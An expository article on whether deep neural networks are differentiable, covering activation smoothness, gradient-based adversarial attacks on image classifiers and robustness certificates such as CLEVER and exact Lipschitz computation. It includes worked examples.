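# The assumption that deep neural networks are differentiable, in adversarial and sensitivity analysis

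## What differentiability means for a layer and for a whole network

A deep neural network is a function composed of layers. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces an output, such as a score for every possible label. Sensitivity analysis measures how the output changes when the input changes a little. Adversarial analysis searches for the small input changes that do the most harm, such as a change to an image that no person would notice but that makes the network misidentify the object. Both usually start from the derivative of the output with respect to the input, so they assume that this derivative exists and, in most cases, that it varies continuously with the input. The assumption holds at every input for some networks, but it can fail at some inputs for many others, including any that use the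 popular activation function ReLU.

### Layers as functions

The plainest deep network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it by a recursion:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(W^{(\ell-1)}x^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad \Phi(x) = W^{(L)}x^{(L)} + b^{(L)}.$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of biases, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, a function of one variable applied separately to each entry of $Wx + b$. These entries are called pre-activations. The map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ is affine, so its derivative is $W$ at every point and its higher derivatives are all zero. Any non-smoothness in the layer must therefore come from $\sigma$.

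A convolutional network (CNN) slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. This looks like a different kind of operation, but it is still affine. Take an input of four numbers and a kernel $(u, v)$. The three weighted sums are $ux_1 + vx_2$, $ux_2 + vx_3$ and $ux_3 + vx_4$, which is the same as multiplying the input by

$$\begin{pmatrix} u & v & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & u & v & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & u & v \end{pmatrix}.$$

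A convolution is a weight matrix with many entries fixed at zero, which Petersen and Zech call sparsity, and the rest repeated, which they call weight sharing. The same is true for images, but the matrix is larger. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) gives the full matrix for convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image.

That leaves three places where smoothness can break: the activation functions, the pooling layers (which shrink an image by summarising small windows of it) and the normalisation layers (which rescale the numbers passing through). If all of these have continuous derivatives, so does the whole network, and the chain rule gives its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, as the product of the layers' Jacobians. But a network can be smooth even when some of its parts are not. Jentzen, Kuckuck and von Wurstemberger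 (2023) note in *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* that $\max(x,0) - \max(-x,0) = x$ for every $x$, so a network with two ReLU units, each of which has a corner at zero, can compute a straight line.

### The smoothness classes

A function is *continuous* if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough. ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, is continuous. The sign function is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, so it jumps at zero and is not continuous.

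A function $f$ is *Lipschitz* if some constant $L$ satisfies $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L|x-y|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. ReLU is Lipschitz with $L = 1$. The function $\sqrt{|x|}$ is continuous but not Lipschitz, because it gets steeper without limit near zero.

A function $f$ is *differentiable at a point* $x$ if the quotient $(f(x+h) - f(x))/h$ approaches the same limit as $h$ shrinks to zero from either side. For ReLU at $x = 0$, the quotient is 1 for every positive $h$ and 0 for every negative $h$, so the derivative does not exist and the graph has a kink. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, is a smooth version of ReLU. Its derivative is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which increases from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero, halfway between ReLU's two slopes.

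A function is *continuously differentiable*, or C1, if it has a derivative everywhere and that derivative is continuous. The function $x^2\sin(1/x)$, with the value 0 at zero, has a derivative everywhere but is not C1. Its slope is 0 at zero but keeps swinging between roughly −1 and 1 at points arbitrarily close to zero, so the derivative at zero can't be used to estimate the derivative nearby. A C2 function has a continuous second derivative as well. The cube $\max(0,x)^3$ is C2 but not C3, because its second derivative, $6\max(0,x)$, is continuous but has no derivative at zero. Softplus has continuous derivatives of every order, so it is C∞.

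A property holds *almost everywhere* if the set of exceptions has zero volume. ReLU is differentiable almost everywhere because its only exception is a single point, which has no length. *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) quotes a theorem that every Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, and that its Lipschitz constant is the smallest upper bound on the size of its derivative. The derivative, where it exists, therefore limits how much a Lipschitz function's output can change for a given change in input. This can fail for functions that are not Lipschitz. For example, the sign function has slope 0 everywhere except at 0, where its output jumps by 2.

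Papers use "kink" and "smooth" in different senses. *Deep Network Approximation* (Zhang, Lu and Zhao, 2024) defines a kink of order $k$ as a point where the $k$-th derivative is continuous but its slope jumps, so ReLU has a kink of order zero. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) follows the common practice of using "kink" only for order zero. It also calls an activation smooth if it has a first derivative at zero, whereas mathematicians often require derivatives of all orders.

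### Common components

The table sorts the usual building blocks by their smoothness as functions of their own input.

| Component | What it computes | Smoothness | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine and convolution layers | weighted sums plus a bias | C∞ | nowhere |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | C∞ | nowhere |
| Tanh | a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1 | C∞ | nowhere |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^x) | C∞ | nowhere |
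| GELU | x times the normal distribution function at x | C∞ | nowhere |
| SiLU (Swish) | x/(1 + e^(−x)) | C∞ | nowhere |
| Softmax | exponentials divided by their sum | C∞ | nowhere |
| Average pooling | mean of each window | C∞ | nowhere |
| Batch normalisation at inference | a fixed shift and rescaling | C∞ | nowhere |
| Layer normalisation, ε > 0 | subtracts the mean, divides by √(variance + ε) | C∞ | nowhere; with ε = 0, inputs with all entries equal |
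| ELU, α = 1 | x if x > 0, otherwise α(e^x − 1) | C1, not C2 | second derivative jumps at 0 |
| ELU, other α > 0 | same formula | Lipschitz, not C1 | kink at 0 |
| SELU | ELU with α ≈ 1.673, times a constant | Lipschitz, not C1 | kink at 0 |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | Lipschitz, not C1 | kink at 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | x if x > 0, otherwise a small multiple of x | Lipschitz, not C1 | kink at 0 |
| Max-pooling | largest entry of each window | Lipschitz, not C1 | ties for the largest entry |
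| Sign | −1 or 1 | discontinuous | jump at 0 |
| Rounding | nearest integer | discontinuous | jumps halfway between integers |

Modern networks tend to use activations near the top of the table. *Universal Smoothness via Bernstein Polynomials* (2026) describes GELU and Swish variants as the prevailing activations in large vision and language models. Max-pooling belongs with ReLU because $\max(a,b) = b + \max(0, a-b)$, so it has a ReLU kink where the pixel values $a$ and $b$ are equal.

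ELU, the exponential linear unit, is easy to misclassify as differentiable because its published formulas assign a slope at zero whether or not one exists. Its slope is α just left of zero and 1 just right of zero, so it is differentiable there only when α = 1. Barron (2017), in *Continuously Differentiable Exponential Linear Units*, made this point and proposed CELU, which replaces $e^x$ with $e^{x/\alpha}$ and so has slope 1 at zero for every positive α. *Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (2015), which introduced ELU, gives the slope at zero as α, while Barron's restatement gives it as 1. For any α other than 1, both values are conventions. SELU has the same kink. Lillo and Cheney call its jump in slope small, but with the standard constants the slope drops from about 1.76 to 1.05, a change about 70 percent as large as the jump in ReLU.

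The other borderline case is normalisation. Batch normalisation standardises each activation, and once training is over it does so with a stored mean and variance, so that, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) points out, it reduces to a linear transform of each activation. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance afresh from every input, and there the small constant ε under the square root is essential. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) observes that without it the operation is not Lipschitz, since an input with zero variance makes the Jacobian infinite. Two entries are enough to see why. Let their difference be $d$. The first normalised entry is then

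$$\frac{d/2}{\sqrt{d^2/4 + \varepsilon}},$$

and for ε = 0 this is exactly the sign of $d$. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the function has every derivative, but its slope at $d = 0$ is about 158. The constant turns a jump into a very steep ramp.

### Differentiable in what?

A network is a function of both its input and its weights. Training varies the weights with the data fixed, while sensitivity and adversarial analysis vary the input with the weights fixed. A network can be differentiable with respect to one and not the other. For example, at $w = 1$, $x = 0$, the unit $\max(0, wx)$ has a kink as a function of $x$ but is constantly zero as a function of $w$. At $w = 0$, $x = 1$, the reverse is true. A result about how often training meets a kink in weight space therefore does not directly show how often an attack meets one in input space.

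During training, batch normalisation computes its statistics from the current batch, so the output for one example depends on the others, as *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) notes. The derivative with respect to the input therefore has a clear meaning for a single image only once those statistics are fixed.

### "Fairly discontinuous"

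Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their abstract says that deep networks learn mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". Taken literally, this is false of the networks they studied, for a reason found later in their paper. They write AlexNet, an image classifier with ReLU and max-pooling, as a chain of layers and bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer with weights: 2.75 for the first convolution, between 7 and 11 for the other four, and between 3.12 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. A function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, though it can be steep. The eight bounds multiply to about 793,000, so even with the normalisation layers left out they would allow the output to move that many times as far as the input. This is only an upper limit, and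 Szegedy and colleagues warn that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist.

Their experiments on handwritten digits found the same failures in models without kinks, so kinks cannot explain them. One network had two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units, which makes it C∞, and misread 1.64 percent of test digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) were enough to make it misread every training digit, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. A classifier with no hidden layer, just a linear map and a softmax, failed under adversarial changes averaging 0.062.

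A classifier is discontinuous in one respect, because its label switches abruptly when one score overtakes another. The same is true of any rule, good or bad, that sorts a continuous range of images into a few categories. The abstract's complaint must therefore be about steepness, meaning how small a change to the image can switch the label.

### Three questions about a derivative

Much confusion in this area comes from treating three questions as one: whether the derivative exists at the input under study, whether the software returns it, and whether it predicts the effect of a perturbation of realistic size.

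A function can be differentiable at a point where software computes its derivative incorrectly. For example, $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope at zero is 1, but a program that differentiates it term by term, and takes ReLU's slope at zero to be 0, will report 0.

A function can have a derivative everywhere and still change over a small step by much more than its derivative predicts. The function softplus(1000x)/1000 is C∞ and, by a bound that Zhang and colleagues derive, differs from ReLU by less than 0.0007 at every $x$. At $x = -0.005$ its slope is about 0.0067, and any correct program will return that number. For a step of 0.01 to the right, the slope predicts a rise of 0.00007, but the actual rise is 0.005, about 75 times as much. ReLU has slope 0 at the same starting point and also rises by 0.005, so smoothing the corner makes the derivative exist everywhere but barely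 improves the prediction.

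## Why analyses of robustness and sensitivity assume a derivative

The assumption is older than adversarial examples. Around 1990, engineers building trained networks into hardware had to store the weights at limited precision, and needed to know how much the resulting errors would change the output. Choi and Choi (1990), in *Sensitivity analysis of weights in multi-layer perceptron realizing continuous mappings*, derived a formula for the effect of random weight errors in an MLP with differentiable activation functions. Many different sets of weights compute roughly the same function, so a designer can use such a formula to choose the set least affected by errors. Choi and Choi (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions*, gave formulas for additive and multiplicative weight errors and for input perturbations.

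If a network's output has a derivative with respect to its weights, the combined effect of many small weight errors is approximately the sum of their separate effects. For a thousand weights, a thousand partial derivatives are therefore enough to estimate the effect of any combination of small errors. The approximation gets worse as the errors grow. Choi and Choi's 1992 simulations agreed well with their formulas for small weight perturbations.

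The same method, applied to inputs, shows which of them matter most to a network's output. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes an R package that computes the derivative of each output of an MLP with respect to each input, at every example in a dataset. The package then computes the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of those derivatives. The mean alone can mislead. For $y = x^2$ at $x = -1, 0, 1$, the derivatives are −2, 0 and 2, which average to zero even though $x$ completely determines $y$.

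Pizarroso and colleagues warn that the derivatives depend on the units of the inputs, and advise users to normalise the inputs. Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate derivatives, because adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. This contradicts their argument that any network that predicts accurately enough will have the same derivatives, whatever its structure and training.

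### From weight errors to attacks

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used the same derivatives to attack networks. They started with a few sigmoid units trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With one input at 1, raising the other from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95. An attacker can use the Jacobian to find such steep regions.

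"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" describes an attack on image classifiers that computes the derivative of every class probability with respect to every pixel. A pixel scores zero if raising its value would lower the probability of the attacker's target class or raise the total probability of the other classes. Otherwise, its score is the derivative for the target class multiplied by the absolute value of the summed derivatives for the other classes. The attack applies this rule to pairs of pixels, changes the highest-scoring pair, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. Against a handwritten-digit classifier, it produced the target label 97.10 percent of the time and changed 4.02 percent of the pixels on average.

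Papernot and colleagues assume only that the network has no cycles and that its activation functions are differentiable. They argue that differentiability is no real restriction, because backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, also requires it. But backpropagation only needs a slope value for each unit, and software supplies one for ReLU even at zero, where ReLU has no derivative, so successful training doesn't show that a network has a derivative at every input.

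The attack by Papernot and colleagues can tolerate an inaccurate derivative because it uses the Jacobian only to rank pixels. When brightening digits, it raises each chosen pixel by 1, the whole range of intensities, which is far too large a step for a derivative to describe reliably. The attacker then runs the network to see whether the label has changed, so a misleading derivative only wastes time. In a proof that no attack exists, the same error could make the conclusion false, and nobody can check every perturbation to find out.

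Some papers assume a differentiable model but test one that has kinks. In *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018) look for the largest box of perturbations that leaves an image's label unchanged, and treat a pixel as important if the box lets it change only a little. They count deep learning models as differentiable, but they test the method on VGG16, an image classifier with ReLU and max-pooling. They replace each class score with its linear approximation and limit every change to 0.1, because the approximation is valid only near the image. The method was useful even though VGG16 does not meet their stated condition. In a test on 200 images, few labels changed even when they greyed out the half of the pixels with the lowest importance scores.

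### The first-order formula

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, state the approximation behind all these methods as a theorem for networks with continuously differentiable activations. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Let layer $\ell$ compute $x_\ell = \sigma(z_\ell)$ with $z_\ell = W_\ell x_{\ell-1} + b_\ell$, and let its input change by $\Delta x_{\ell-1}$. The affine part passes the change on exactly:

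$$\Delta z_\ell = W_\ell\,\Delta x_{\ell-1}.$$

The activation function then acts on each pre-activation $z$ separately, and here the proof uses differentiability:

$$\sigma(z + \Delta z) \approx \sigma(z) + \sigma'(z)\,\Delta z.$$

This is the only step that needs a derivative. If $\sigma$ has one at $z$, the error in this line shrinks faster than $\Delta z$ does. Put the slopes $\sigma'(z)$ of the layer's units on the diagonal of a matrix $D_\ell$. The layer's output then changes by about $D_\ell W_\ell\,\Delta x_{\ell-1}$, and repeating the argument for all $L$ layers gives

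$$\Delta f \approx D_L W_L\, D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1\, \Delta x_0.$$

The product of matrices is the network's Jacobian at the input. If the last layer has no activation function, $D_L$ is the identity matrix.

For the argument to hold at a single input, it is enough that each activation function has a derivative at the pre-activation it receives, which is a weaker condition than Balda and colleagues assume. Continuity of the derivative matters when the input changes, because it ensures that nearby inputs have similar Jacobians.

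A small ReLU network shows both cases. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + 2\max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2).$$

At the input (1, 2) the pre-activations are −1 and 4, so only the second unit is active. The Jacobian is (4, 2) and the output is 8. For a step of (0.1, −0.1) the formula predicts a rise of 0.2, which is exact. For a step of (1, −1) it predicts a rise of 2, but the output rises by 5 because the first unit becomes active during the step.

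At the input (2, 2), the first pre-activation is exactly zero. Raising $x_1$ by a small amount $h$ raises the output by $7h$, but lowering it by $h$ lowers the output by only $4h$, so no single slope fits both directions. Balda and colleagues suggest using a sub-derivative where an activation has no derivative. For ReLU at zero, this can be any number from 0 to 1. If we choose 0, the formula gives a rise of $4h$ when $x_1$ increases by $h$. The true rise is $7h$, so the formula misses three sevenths of the change, however small $h$ is.

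Balda and colleagues use the formula to turn the search for an attack into an easy optimisation problem. Let $m(x)$ be the margin, the smallest lead of the predicted class over any other. They replace $m$ with its linear approximation and minimise it over perturbations of size at most ε. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the solution changes each one by exactly ε, in the direction that lowers the margin. Using the training loss instead of the margin gives the fast gradient sign method, one of the best-known attacks.

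The linear approximation also predicts the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which is the margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient. This is only a prediction because it uses the gradient at one point. Balda and colleagues propose the average of this ratio as a measure of robustness. The margin can lack a derivative even in a network made entirely of sigmoids, because it is the smallest of the predicted class's leads over its rivals and has a kink where the two closest rivals tie.

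### An influence measure that does not depend on units

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, tackle the problem of units that Pizarroso and colleagues solve by normalising. They use information geometry, which measures the distance between two inputs by how much the predicted probabilities differ. Let ω be a perturbation of the image, of the weights or of both, let $P(y)$ be the predicted probability of class $y$, and let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss. With gradients taken with respect to ω and written as rows, their influence measure is

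$$\mathrm{FI} = \nabla f\, G^{\dagger}\, \nabla f^{\top}, \qquad G = \sum_y P(y)\, \nabla \log P(y)^{\top}\, \nabla \log P(y).$$

For very small perturbations, FI is the largest squared change in $f$ per squared unit of distance. The † denotes a pseudoinverse, which is needed because $G$ has no ordinary inverse when there are more pixels than classes. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every derivative by 255 but leaves FI the same.

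The measure therefore uses the derivatives of the quantity $f$ and of the logarithm of each class probability. Shu and Zhu assume that the probabilities are positive and "sufficiently smooth". Their derivation expands $f$ to second order, but the second-order terms vanish in the limit, so continuous first derivatives near the unperturbed point are enough. They work out the formula for a network of sigmoids, which meets this condition everywhere, but run their experiments on ResNet50 and DenseNet121, image classifiers that use ReLU.

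For whole images, the gradients turn out to matter less than the formula suggests. Take two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the true one, and let $s$ be the difference between the two scores, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $f = -\log p$, we get

$$\nabla f = -(1-p)\,\nabla s, \qquad G = p(1-p)\,\nabla s^{\top}\nabla s, \qquad \mathrm{FI} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The gradient of $s$ cancels, leaving only the odds against the true class, which are 0.11 for $p = 0.9$ and 1 for $p = 0.5$. The same happens with ten classes if the Jacobian of the scores has full rank, which is easy to satisfy with thousands of pixels. It also happens when ω perturbs all the weights. This would explain why Shu and Zhu found very similar patterns on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, whether they perturbed the images or the weights.

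The gradients do matter when ω is a single pixel and there are many classes, because one pixel cannot change ten scores independently. Shu and Zhu use this single-pixel version to map the vulnerable parts of an image, and show two images in which they attacked only the pixel with the highest value.

### From a gradient to a guarantee

A robustness certificate has to cover every perturbation up to some size, so the gradient at one point is not enough. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use the largest gradient in a whole ball around the input. Let $c$ be the predicted class, let $j$ be a rival, and let $g = f_c - f_j$ be the lead of $c$ over $j$. An attack towards $j$ has to bring $g$ down to zero. If $g$ is continuously differentiable, its change along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ is the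 integral of its slope:

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla g(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\; dt.$$

Hölder's inequality bounds $|\nabla g \cdot \delta|$ by $\|\nabla g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. If we measure perturbations by Euclidean length ($p = 2$), we measure gradients the same way. If we measure perturbations by the largest change to any pixel ($p = \infty$), we measure gradients by the sum of the absolute values of their entries ($q = 1$).

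Now let $M_j(R)$ be the largest value of $\|\nabla g\|_q$ within distance $R$ of $x$. As long as δ stays in that ball,

$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - M_j(R)\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

The rival cannot overtake while $\|\delta\|_p$ is smaller than $g(x)/M_j(R)$. Each rival $j$ has its own lead $g_j$ to overcome, so a ball of radius $R$ guarantees the class up to a distance of

$$r(R) = \min\Big(R,\ \min_{j}\, \frac{g_j(x)}{M_j(R)}\Big),$$

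and the certified radius is the largest $r(R)$ that any choice of $R$ gives.

Suppose there is one rival, the lead is 2, and the gradient's norm is at most 4 within a ball of radius 1. The lead can fall by at most 4 per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero within a distance of less than 2/4 = 0.5. Since 0.5 is inside the ball, where the bound holds, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 changes the class. With a lead of 6 the ratio would be 1.5, but we could certify robustness only up to a distance of 1, because we know nothing about the gradient outside the ball.

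The linear approximation can give a much higher estimate of robustness. If the gradient at $x$ has norm 1, dividing the lead by that norm gives an estimated attack distance of 2, four times the certified radius.

Hein and Andriushchenko derive the bound for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the activation's slope increases with its input, so a unit with input weights $u$ and no bias has a slope of at most $\sigma'(u\cdot x + R\|u\|_2)$ anywhere in a Euclidean ball of radius $R$. Combining the units' largest and smallest slopes gives an upper bound on $M_j(R)$. The calculation is much harder for deeper networks because it has to follow almost every path through the network separately. In their experiments, the local bounds on the gradient were up to eight times smaller than bounds that hold for all inputs, and a smaller bound gives a larger certified radius.

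### Replacing the derivative with a Lipschitz constant

The proof uses continuous differentiability in two places. The gradient must exist along the line for the integral to be defined, and continuity guarantees that the gradient has a largest value in the ball. ReLU networks can fail the first requirement along an entire line. In the small network above, the gradient does not exist at any point with $x_1 = x_2 > 0$, so there is no gradient to integrate when an attack moves along this line.

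But the conclusion only requires a limit on how fast $g$ can fall. If $g$ is Lipschitz on the ball with constant $L$, then $g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - L\|\delta\|$ by definition, so perturbations within the ball that are smaller than $g(x)/L$ cannot change the class. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove the certificate this way, without an integral, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Hein and Andriushchenko note in a footnote that, for a function made of continuously differentiable pieces, the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm. They still used a version of softplus in their experiments.

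The small network illustrates the Lipschitz version. We treat its output as the lead of one class over another, which is 8 at (1, 2), and measure a perturbation by the larger of its two entries in absolute value. The gradient near this input is (4, 2), with size 4 + 2 = 6. Where $x_1 > x_2$ and both units are active, the gradient is (7, −1), with size 7 + 1 = 8. This is the largest size it reaches anywhere, so the certified radius is 8/8 = 1. The nearest input where the lead is zero is (−1/3, 2/3), at a distance of 4/3. The certified radius is valid but a quarter smaller than this distance, because it is calculated from the gradient in a steeper region that the shortest attack does not pass through.

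A narrower definition of the Lipschitz constant can give a larger certificate. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes the original input and considers only the slopes of straight lines from there to other points, so a certificate based on them does not require the network to be smooth anywhere. Suppose a ReLU unit starts at a pre-activation of −1 and a perturbation can move it by up to 2. The steepest such line runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1/2, although ReLU has slope 1 for half of that distance.

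In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023), Ebihara, Dai and colleagues use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to compute upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. They also give a test that can confirm that a bound is exact. Because the semidefinite programs become intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, Ebihara and colleagues construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

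### Estimating the largest gradient by sampling

Weng and colleagues wanted a score for networks far too large for such calculations. They first extended the certificate to ReLU networks using one-sided directional derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as the input starts to move in a given direction. ReLU has these derivatives even at its kink. They then estimated the largest gradient from random samples and called the resulting score CLEVER.

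The procedure draws 1,024 random points from a ball around the input, computes the gradient of the lead at each, and keeps the largest norm. It does this 500 times and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. Distributions in this family describe maxima that have a finite upper limit, and the fitted limit is the estimate of the largest gradient norm. The score is the lead divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball, which was 5 in the experiments. Kinks do not interfere with the sampling, because a random point has no chance of landing exactly on one.

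The score is still not a proof, because the samples can miss the steepest part of the ball. Dividing by too small a gradient then gives too large a radius, which is an error in the unsafe direction. In the small network, the steep region fills one eighth of the box within distance 1 of (1, 2), and ten random points miss it 26 percent of the time. In a large network, the steepest region may fill a much smaller fraction of the ball. If that fraction is one ten-millionth, the probability that all 512,000 samples miss the region is about 95 percent. The fitted distribution can't correct for this, because it only extrapolates from the sampled gradients.

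The theory behind the fit also has a gap for ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues rely on a theorem about the limiting distribution of the maximum of many samples. The theorem requires that this limit not collapse to a single value. The scores of a ReLU network have only finitely many different gradients, so with enough samples the maximum settles on the largest one and the limit does collapse. In practice there are so many gradients that a smooth curve can fit well. Weng and colleagues tested the fit for each image, and the test did not reject it for close to 100 percent of images.

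In their own experiments, the score sometimes failed as a lower bound. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the size of any successful attack, but on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded the Euclidean size of a successful attack for 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on the target class. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, this happened for at most 4 percent of images. When they measured attacks by the largest change to any pixel, it did not happen on any of the three networks.

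Kinks can't explain these failures, because one of the worst cases was a smooth network, an MLP with one hidden layer of softplus units that Weng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. For the wrong class that was easiest to reach, the average score was 0.599, but the average successful attack had size 0.262. A likely reason is that uniform samples from the ball are rarely close to the image. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, and in that many dimensions 99.8 percent of a Euclidean ball of radius 5 lies more than 4.99 from its centre. Almost all the samples are therefore about 19 times as far from the image as the attacks, and give little information about gradients close to it.

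CLEVER is more useful as a rough, attack-independent way to compare networks. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later added a curvature-based version for twice differentiable classifiers and a way to handle gradient masking.

### Computing the constant exactly

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, replace sampling with an exhaustive search. They start from Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which extends the Clarke subdifferential to functions with several outputs. At a given point, it consists of the limits of the Jacobians as points where the function is differentiable approach that point, together with every weighted average of those limits. For the small network at (2, 2), the limits are (4, 2) and (7, −1), and the generalised Jacobian is the line segment between them.

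Jordan and Dimakis prove that the Lipschitz constant of any Lipschitz function over a region is the largest norm in its generalised Jacobian over that region. This extends the rule for smooth functions to functions that may lack a derivative at some points.

Their algorithm, LipMIP, gives each ReLU unit a switch $a$. The switch is 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 if it is negative, and it may take either value at zero. The gradient is then a fixed expression in the weights and the switches. For the small network, with perturbations measured by the larger entry, the algorithm maximises

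$$|3a_1 + 4a_2| + |-3a_1 + 2a_2|$$

over the switch settings that some input in the region can produce. Within distance 1 of (1, 2) the second unit is always on, so $a_2 = 1$. The first unit can be off, which gives 6, or on, which gives 8. The exact constant is therefore 8. For larger networks, a mixed-integer programming solver searches the possible settings and proves that it has found the maximum.

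The method gives exact constants for networks with one output when the size of a perturbation is measured by its largest absolute entry or by the sum of its absolute entries. It also requires the network to be in "general position", meaning that the kinks of different units have no exceptional intersections. With two inputs, for example, the kinks of three units must not all pass through one point. Almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition, which guarantees that multiplying the layers' slopes at a kink, with each ReLU slope at zero chosen between 0 and 1, gives an element of the generalised Jacobian.

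In the worst case, the method's running time grows exponentially. Jordan and Dimakis doubt that it will scale to the largest image classifiers, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound, so a certificate based on that bound remains safe. They cite an earlier theorem that computing the exact constant for Euclidean distance is NP-hard.

### Recent theory that states its conditions

Some recent papers state their assumptions at kinks more openly. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, study training in which the usual loss has an added penalty on the size of the Jacobian. They use the first-order formula to show that this penalised loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss under attack. To show that the benefit extends beyond the training data, they need the Jacobian's size to change gradually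 as the weights change. They prove this for ReLU networks, assuming that no pre-activation is exactly zero.

As worded, that assumption is too weak. For the network $\max(0,\, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ at the input (1, 0), changing the weights from (0.001, 1) to (−0.001, 1) changes the pre-activation from 0.001 to −0.001 and the gradient with respect to the input from (0.001, 1) to zero. Neither pre-activation is zero, but the squared size of the gradient drops from about 1 to 0 over a weight change of 0.002. That is a rate of about 500, while Wu and Li's formula allows about 8. The result needs a stronger condition, such as that no pre-activation changes sign between the two sets of weights.

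The method worked well on a ReLU network. Wu and Li trained a five-layer MLP on 1,000 handwritten digits and attacked it with perturbations of Euclidean size 0.5. The strongest penalty they report reduced the squared size of the Jacobian from 1,280 to 3.1. Accuracy on attacked test images rose from 69.2 to 87.6 percent, and ordinary accuracy from 89.5 to 93.6 percent.

Continuity of the gradient matters more in *Adversarial flows*, by Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024). They study the iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. They prove that, for at least some sequence of shrinking steps, the path approaches a continuous curve that raises the loss as fast as possible while moving at a limited speed. The proof assumes that the loss is continuously differentiable in the input and that its gradient is Lipschitz.

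These conditions ensure that the gradient barely changes from one tiny step to the next. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump at a kink however small the steps are, so the theorem does not apply. Parts of Weigand and colleagues' general theory allow kinks if the function they minimise, here the negative of the loss, is the sum of a continuously differentiable function and a convex one. This permits only kinks where the slope jumps up, as in ReLU, but a network with both positive and negative weights usually also has kinks where the slope jumps down.

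The table compares the smoothness that each work states with the weakest condition that is enough for its argument.

| Result | Smoothness stated | Weakest condition that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of weight and input errors (Choi and Choi) | differentiable activations | a derivative at each pre-activation that occurs |
| Input derivatives over a dataset (Pizarroso and colleagues) | derivatives of the activations | a derivative at each example |
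| Attack by ranking pixels (Papernot and colleagues) | differentiable activations | none for a successful attack, which the attacker checks by running the network |
| First-order formula (Balda and colleagues) | C1 activations | a derivative at each pre-activation that occurs |
| Largest box with the same label (Hara and colleagues) | differentiable model | a derivative at the image, for the linear approximation |
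| Influence measure (Shu and Zhu) | "sufficiently smooth" probabilities | C1 near the unperturbed point |
| Certified radius (Hein and Andriushchenko) | C1 class scores | a limit on the slope of straight lines from the input, which any Lipschitz function has |
| CLEVER score (Weng and colleagues) | C1 scores, or a ReLU network | Lipschitz, with a derivative almost everywhere, for an estimate; no smoothness makes it a proof |
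| Lipschitz constant from generalised Jacobians (Jordan and Dimakis) | Lipschitz | Lipschitz; the exact algorithm also needs a ReLU network in general position |
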